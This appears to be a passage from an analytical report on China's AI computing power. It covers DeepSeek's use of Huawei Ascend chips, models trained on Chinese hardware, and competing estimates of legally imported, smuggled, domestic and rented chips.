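DeepSeek's use of Ascends for inference is much better documented. In a leaked talk with investors in July 2026, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he said were equivalent to about 4,000 Blackwells. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* that 950DTs were serving V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users by December.

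On paper, the 950DT has 17% of a GB200's 8-bit arithmetic speed but half its memory bandwidth, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. DeepSeek raised the chip's output from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800, partly by spreading the model over 64 chips instead of 32. That is about 30% of a GB200's output at a similar response speed, so Liang's ratio of four to one, if anything, slightly understated the Huawei chip's performance.

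Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does as much training work as eight to ten Ascends. At that rate, all 16,000 of DeepSeek's Huawei chips would equal 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. They could perhaps have trained V4-Pro in two to five months, but DeepSeek would have had none left to serve its users.

The difference is partly because training depends more on arithmetic than serving a model does, and partly because of software. Huawei released CANN, its software for programming its chips, twelve years after NVIDIA released CUDA. Blablová and Rahman found that developers often complain about CANN's crashes and poor documentation. Engineers serving a model can spend months tuning the same few calculations, because the model doesn't change. Training also needs programs for the backward pass and for updating the parameters, and researchers keep changing the model's design.

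Even running trained models on Ascend chips can be difficult for companies without DeepSeek's engineers. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Its developers had to rewrite large parts of the original, and it still lacks some features available on NVIDIA chips.

DeepSeek is filling some of these gaps. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of its programs for matrix arithmetic and for communication between chips. The communication library supports training, but DeepSeek measured its speed on an experimental setup it had tuned by hand, according to Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026). In October, the DeepInfer features that guarantee identical results from identical inputs worked only on NVIDIA chips. That guarantee matters even more in training,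 where, according to the V4 paper, engineers can more easily find the cause of a sudden jump in the model's error if they can repeat the calculation exactly.

Long training runs also need reliable chips. If a chip fails while serving users, the operator can send those users' questions to another copy of the model. In training, all the chips work on one model and none can start the next step until the others finish, so one failure can stop the whole run. Suppose each chip in a cluster of 50,000 fails once in five years on average. The cluster would have about 27 failures a day, and if each stopped training for 20 minutes, the run would lose nine hours a day. Cunningham assumes that a large cluster of Chinese chips makes progress only 40% to 75% of the time.

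Links between chips are a smaller problem than one might expect, at least inside one of Huawei's SuperPoDs. DeepSeek calculated how fast they must be for V4-Pro's chips to send data while they compute, without ever waiting for it. A chip needs one byte a second of link speed for every 6,144 operations a second:

1,034 trillion ÷ 6,144 ≈ 168 gigabytes a second

This is the requirement for a 950DT, whose links carry up to 2,000 gigabytes a second in both directions combined. But the calculation covers only traffic between the model's experts. During training, chips must also combine their parameter updates across the whole cluster, where links are slower and one faulty machine can delay thousands of others.

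### Models trained on Chinese chips

Several developers say they have overcome these problems.

| Developer | Model | Parameters | Chinese chips used | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek | Spark 3.5 (2024) | unknown | number unknown | reports that it used only Chinese hardware |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | 718 billion | about 6,000 Ascends | Huawei's own technical results |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 (2026) | 1.6 trillion | more than 50,000, type not named | company's model report; no NVIDIA fingerprint found |
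| Group including Huawei | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training only | 1.6 trillion | at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Shenzhen city government |

The Shenzhen result, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, is the least relevant to pre-training because the group adjusted all the parameters of a model that DeepSeek had already trained.

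Meituan, a food-delivery company, has by far the most impressive claim. LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on 35 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that comes to

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

V4-Pro comes to about 0.97 × 10²⁵, so the two runs were almost the same size. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and suggests the older 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates Meituan's run took about 1.7 million chip-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. On DePue's figures, V4-Pro took roughly 150,000 to 180,000 chip-days on Blackwells, about a tenth as many.

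Meituan's account is consistent, and DePue looked for an NVIDIA fingerprint and found none, which supports it. But the company hasn't disclosed how long training took or how often chips failed. LongCat also performs below the leading models, although that may be due as much to Meituan's methods as to its chips.

Ríos and colleagues found that Zhipu was the only notable developer whose training documents mentioned Ascend chips. Yet the newest Zhipu model that DePue could read had the fingerprint of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Both findings can be right, since a company can train one model on Ascend chips and another on NVIDIA chips.

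### Has the 90% changed?

Blablová and Rahman examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western chips. Nobody seems to have repeated that count for later models. In 2026, Ríos and colleagues examined nearly 4,000 popular models from around the world. They found signs of NVIDIA chips for 1,581, but no sign of any particular hardware for at least 40%. They conclude that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips alongside foreign ones, but their data can't be used to update the 90% figure.

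DePue reports on the newest readable models from ten Chinese developers. Those from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, and those from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun match its Hopper chips. Only Meituan's has no NVIDIA fingerprint. NVIDIA's share is therefore 90%, the same as before, though the comparison is rough because the sample is tiny and excludes models whose parameters are secret. The results give no sign that leading developers had stopped using NVIDIA chips for pre-training by late 2026.

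### The plan for V5

DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), which cites industry sources quoted in the Chinese press. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, puts the training in 2027 and describes the Ascend 950 as the core hardware. The Information reported in October that Huawei engineers were already working in DeepSeek's offices and that DeepSeek was helping to design future Ascend chips.

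In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. They argue that the two companies need each other because DeepSeek can't buy enough computing power and Huawei has no leading AI developer of its own to demonstrate its chips.

The 160,000 950DTs that DeepSeek wants to install in Inner Mongolia would equal 16,000 to 20,000 GB300s for training, by Cunningham's ratio. That is about eight times the cluster that V4-Pro probably needed, so DeepSeek would have plenty of computing power even with weak chips. Getting the chips is harder, since Huawei was still testing its 950DT systems in October 2026. If DeepSeek publishes V5's parameters, outsiders can check them for signs of training on NVIDIA chips, and a breakdown of chip-hours like the one for V3 would show how much of the training ran on Ascends.

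## How much each channel supplies, by the published estimates

ChinaTalk published the most detailed public count in April 2026. It covers legally imported, smuggled, Chinese-designed and rented chips, which total about 2.8 million H100e. The table shows each channel's share of that total and of the chips China owns.

| Channel | H100e | 90% range | Share of total | Share of owned chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
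| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% | 25% |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% | 50% |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% | – |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% | 1,816,000 chips' worth |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese-designed chips come mostly from company accounts and Epoch AI's sales data. The figures for smuggling and overseas rental come from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show how much the results vary.

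For rented chips, ChinaTalk set a range for each known cluster, the most important being Oracle's in Johor. It added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres based on tender documents and press reports, then applied a multiplier, necessarily a guess, to account for undiscovered rentals.

ChinaTalk's overall range is probably too wide, because it seems to have added up the four low ends and the four high ends. The true total would be as low as the bottom of that range only if all four estimates were far too high. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.2 to 4 million.

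ChinaTalk doesn't count Ascends with TSMC-made dies separately. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* treats about 3 million of these dies as equivalent to roughly a million H100s, which seems to leave out packaging losses. If all the Ascends that ChinaTalk counts contain these dies, front companies supplied a quarter of China's total computing power and the smaller Chinese designers supplied only 7%.

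### A check from the demand side

A day later ChinaTalk published a second estimate, by Nick Corvino, who started from what Chinese companies do with their chips:

- Running finished models keeps about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock.
- Chips deployed for this work are busy about 55% of the time, so companies need 431,000.
- Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80% of capacity provides 2,336 hours per chip, so companies need another 128,000.

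Those two add up to about 558,000 H100e. ChinaTalk then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

At 30% the answer is 1.9 million, and at 10% it is 5.6 million.

Many of the workload figures are also rough. The training estimate is based on DeepSeek's disclosed chip-hours for V3, increased by half in case Chinese developers understate their computing, and then extended to other developers. Business customers account for 50,000 H100e, based on OpenAI's disclosures and a guess that Chinese demand is 40% of American demand. Another 45,000 are for surveillance, military and industrial uses, about which there is very little public information. The estimate for about 300 million casual chatbot users is only around 1,000 H100e.

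The two ChinaTalk analysts did not compare numbers until both had finished, so neither adjusted his answer to match the other's. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the demand calculation appears to count idle time twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20% as the share of chips "doing anything at a given moment", yet the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle for part of the day or year. The chips actually working at an average moment are the 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training:

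271,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 1.36 million

ChinaTalk's arithmetic works if the 20% instead means the share of chips in service at all. That is hard to believe, because four fifths of China's chips would have to be in transit, in reserve or waiting for their next training run while companies there pay $850,000 for an H200 server.

The two totals may also measure different things. The 20% refers to chips China has bought, while the supply-side total includes a million H100e that it only rents. Without the rented chips, the supply-side total is 1.8 million, slightly below the bottom of the demand-side range. So the demand estimate is useful mainly as a rough minimum. China probably couldn't run its known AI services on much less than half a million H100e.

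### How the smuggling estimates grew

In *AI chip smuggling into China* (October 2023), Grunewald and Aird estimated that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year. They thought smugglers could bring in about 5,500 in 2025 if they tried to operate on a large scale, with a 95% range of 150 to 200,000. They also foresaw that the larger schemes might work through cloud companies in third countries, which would buy chips in bulk and send them on.

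*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 CNAS paper by Grunewald and Fist, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024 alone, with a 90% range of about 20,000 to 800,000. That estimate is much higher than Grunewald's earlier figure. Both later estimates for 2025 are above 200,000 chips, the top of the 2023 forecast's range.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 | H100e, both years |
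|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | taken from CNAS | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

ChinaTalk counted each chip in the CNAS estimate as one H100. Epoch AI estimates that about a third were the much slower A100, which would make ChinaTalk's 2024 figure about 37,000 H100e too high. For 2025, Epoch AI counts more chips than ChinaTalk and assumes about half were Blackwells.

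These numbers depend heavily on which cases are public. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, which raised it to 312,000.

### Epoch AI's two methods

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e of chips were smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It reaches this figure by estimating the same chips twice, once as they leave legal supply chains and once as dealers sell them in China.

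The diversion estimate starts with public allegations covering about 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nearly 90% of that. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing ones. It also makes a general allowance for false or exaggerated reports, counting about 80% of what remains. Using the middle of each range gives a simplified version:

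- Supermicro: 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000
- Megaspeed: 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000
- all other cases: about 30,000

These add up to 191,000, and the allowance for bad reports lowers them to about 153,000. The last step is to divide by the share of smuggling that ever comes to light. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%:

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000 H100e

With a detection rate of 10%, the answer is 1.53 million, and with 80% it is 191,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so this one assumption can account for almost the whole range. (A note to the estimate gives the top of the detection range as 60% rather than 80%. That would raise the low answer to 255,000.)

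No data show what share of chip smuggling authorities detect, so Epoch AI looked at other crimes. Authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than many other illicit trades because a smuggler who is caught once leaves records of earlier deals.

A detection rate of 25% implies about 459,000 undetected H100e, more than three times what the front company in the Supermicro case bought. Many small schemes could add up to that, but large schemes are harder to hide, and two large ones make up almost all of the known total. Since Epoch AI published its estimate in April, US prosecutors have announced only the Earthmade case, which would add at most 8,500 chips. This is slight evidence that the detection rate is higher than 25%, though investigations can take years to become public.

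Epoch AI's resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each one sells, as the CNAS paper did. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. Its median values are about 75 dealers and 1,570 chips per dealer, or roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which brings the total number of smuggled chips to 144,000.

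For 2025, the estimate uses a wider range for the number of dealers, 20 to 200, because fewer reporters had counted them. It also allows for much larger dealers during the period when the United States was blocking the H20. The total for both years is about 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. A plain average of the two medians would be 615,000, and the extra weight on diversion should lower it. The published median is higher because both estimates include a small chance of very large totals, which raises the median of the averaged draws. Averaging also narrows the range, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods use some of the same cases, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater.

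### A third of the total, or a sixth?

Epoch AI describes smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's computing power, while ChinaTalk's figures give 16%. Much of the difference comes from Epoch AI leaving out rented chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's own share for smuggling rises to 25%. Putting Epoch AI's larger smuggling figure in place of ChinaTalk's does the rest:

660,000 ÷ (460,000 + 904,000 + 660,000) ≈ 33%

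Adding back the one million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China rents would lower Epoch AI's figure for smuggled chips to 22% of the total. This lower share better shows how much Chinese developers depend on smugglers, but the higher share, which excludes rentals, is the right one for judging how well the United States keeps chips out of China. At the top of Epoch AI's range, smugglers would have supplied more of the chips China owns than the legal and domestic channels combined.

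### A forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents during 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100s per B300, the central estimate is 800,000 H100e. The forecast covers one year's additions, so it should be compared with the annual smuggling estimates rather than ChinaTalk's estimate of a total stock of 2.8 million. It excludes rented chips.

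He expected about 60% to be legally imported H200s and 25% to be Ascends made in China. Smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through front companies would supply the rest.

His medians for the separate channels don't add up to his total or match these percentages, which is normal when some channels may supply either very little or a lot. If each of three independent channels has a 60% chance of supplying nothing and a 40% chance of supplying 100,000 chips, the median for each is zero. But there is only a 22% chance that all three supply nothing, and the median for the total is 100,000. Each channel still supplies a third of the chips on average.

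This doesn't explain every mismatch. Grunewald's production calculation gave 612,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 470,000 H100e, but 25% of his total is only 200,000. He may have converted the chips at a different rate, or his forecast may have included many scenarios with scarcer memory.

Grunewald's forecast implied about 480,000 H200s, at 2.5 H100s per B300. By November, Chinese companies on the mainland had received perhaps 100,000, and another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. If the other channels supplied what he expected, China's total for the year would be about 168,000 B300-equivalents, close to the bottom of his range. Including the Hong Kong chips would raise it to about 408,000, well inside the range. Grunewald underestimated how many H200s would be shipped towards China, but Beijing let in far fewer than he expected.

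His figure for the remaining channels could be too low. They make up 15% of the forecast, or about 120,000 H100e, which is a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in during 2025. The large supply of legal H200s that might have reduced smuggling that much never came, and unofficial prices rose.

By August, TrendForce expected domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026 and considered H200 shipments highly uncertain (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). Grunewald's earlier forecast put Ascend chips at less than a third of the legal supply. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because domestic chips would have a larger share by number than by computing power.

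### Newer estimates are much higher

Estimates from autumn 2026 put China's total well above 2.8 million H100e. In these estimates, most of the increase comes from chips China owns, and the figures for rented chips have hardly changed.

| Estimate | Total H100e | Rented H100e | Rented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | 1.03 million | 36% |
| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 million | 1 million | 22% |
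| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 6 million (implied) | about 1.2 million | about 20% |

The IFP figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Hindustan Times' December article *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* says IFP estimates that smuggled chips supply about a fifth, which would be about 900,000 H100e if it refers to the same total. IFP expected the total to reach 8.8 million H100e in 2027, with rented chips growing to 2.8 million. It made that forecast before the United States restricted remote access.

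That leaves 2.7 million for legal imports and Chinese designs. China has legally imported perhaps 560,000, including the H200s that got through, so Chinese designs would account for about 2.1 million, more than twice ChinaTalk's April figure. The 750,000 950PRs Huawei hoped to make in 2026 would add only about 370,000, too few to explain the increase. IFP may count more chips from the smaller makers, or rate Chinese chips more highly.

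ChinaTalk's November model raises the same problem. It estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's supply and a third, or about 1.2 million H100e, of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models. ChinaTalk also compares the whole rented pool to the 1.12 million H200s that ByteDance and Alibaba asked to buy. If that pool is about 1.2 million and a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, of which 4.8 million is owned.

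ChinaTalk's April figure for owned chips was 1.8 million. Chinese companies can't have acquired 3 million H100e in seven months, since that is nearly four times what Grunewald forecast for the whole year. Most of the increase must come from a change in method, so the drop in the rented share from more than a third to a fifth doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less.

Chinese companies were probably renting a lot more. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch AI's data that sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100e between January and October. If the pool is now 1.2 million, it was about 500,000 at the start of the year, which is below the bottom of ChinaTalk's April range. The April estimate may have included clusters still under construction.

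In May, King estimated lower and upper limits for the rented total. She started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips reserved for leading American developers. That left an upper limit of about 9 million H100e, which is loose because it assumes Chinese companies rent every available chip in the world. Her lower limit, 670,000 H100e, came from reported Chinese rentals, and she thought the true figure was probably close to it.

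### Beijing's own figures

Chinese officials publish totals in exaflops, each of which is a million trillion operations a second. A reader of ChinaTalk's April article pointed to an official speech on the website of the National Data Administration that gave 1,590 exaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals

1,590 million trillion ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 1.6 million H100e

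Officials seem more likely to have used 16-bit speeds, which give a figure fairly close to the 1.8 million H100e of owned chips that ChinaTalk counted. With 8-bit speeds, the figure would be only 800,000, less than China had obtained from legal imports and its own designers.

The total had reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026, according to a senior official at a state research centre quoted in 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. On the same assumption, that is 2.6 million H100e, close to the 2.7 million that IFP's figures leave for legal and Chinese-designed chips. Nobody has said whether the official total includes smuggled chips.

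The official growth rate looks odd, though. The September figure was 146% higher than a year earlier, which implies about 1,050 exaflops in September 2025. China would then have added 540 exaflops, the equivalent of more than half a million H100s, over the next three months, while NVIDIA was selling it almost nothing. Officials probably used different definitions, or local governments reported older data centres late.

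Market researchers give similar totals. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that IDC and the server maker Inspur forecast 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026. The 87.9% growth rate implies 1,371 exaflops for 2025.

VPK.name's *Реальная мощность ИИ в Китае может оказаться в тысячи раз больше* claims that China has 6,000 times more computing power than people thought. It compares a government total of 1,882 exaflops with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers. The ranking doesn't cover cloud data centres, which hold most AI chips, so the ratio isn't evidence of hidden capacity.

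### China's share of the world's computing power

ChinaTalk's April total was about 14% of the 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and the chips China owned were about 9%. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, at about 10% since 2022, and its *Geopolitics of AI* gives the US share as 72%.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives an older, often quoted split of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. It compared only the known AI supercomputers in a dataset, which leaves out chips in unreported clusters, so the difference between its 15% and the newer 10% doesn't show that China's share has fallen.

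But Epoch AI's yearly figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, suggest that the United States is pulling ahead. The US share of new computing power was 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Over the whole period, China received 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

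Other comparisons favour the United States even more. IFP estimates that it has about 16 times China's computing power for training AI, compared with about 7 times in Epoch AI's figures. The IFP ratio can't refer to all chips, because 16 times China's 4.6 million H100e would be 74 million. According to Epoch AI, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the whole world would have only around 40 million H100e by autumn 2026. King puts China's projected ownership in 2026 at less than 5% of America's. She probably means the chips each country gains that year, since the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk says China owns would be about 11% of the 16 million she attributes to American cloud providers.

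Individual American companies have as much computing power as some of these channels supply to all of China. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about what Elon Musk's xAI had at the end of 2025, and the 1.2 million H100e that China rents is roughly what Anthropic was using then. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites a May 2026 estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as the entire Chinese AI industry.

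China's own chip production is growing, but from a much smaller base. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI expects the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have, combined, less than 4% of the computing power of all the chips NVIDIA sells that year. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in one recent quarter, more than all the Huawei 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count.
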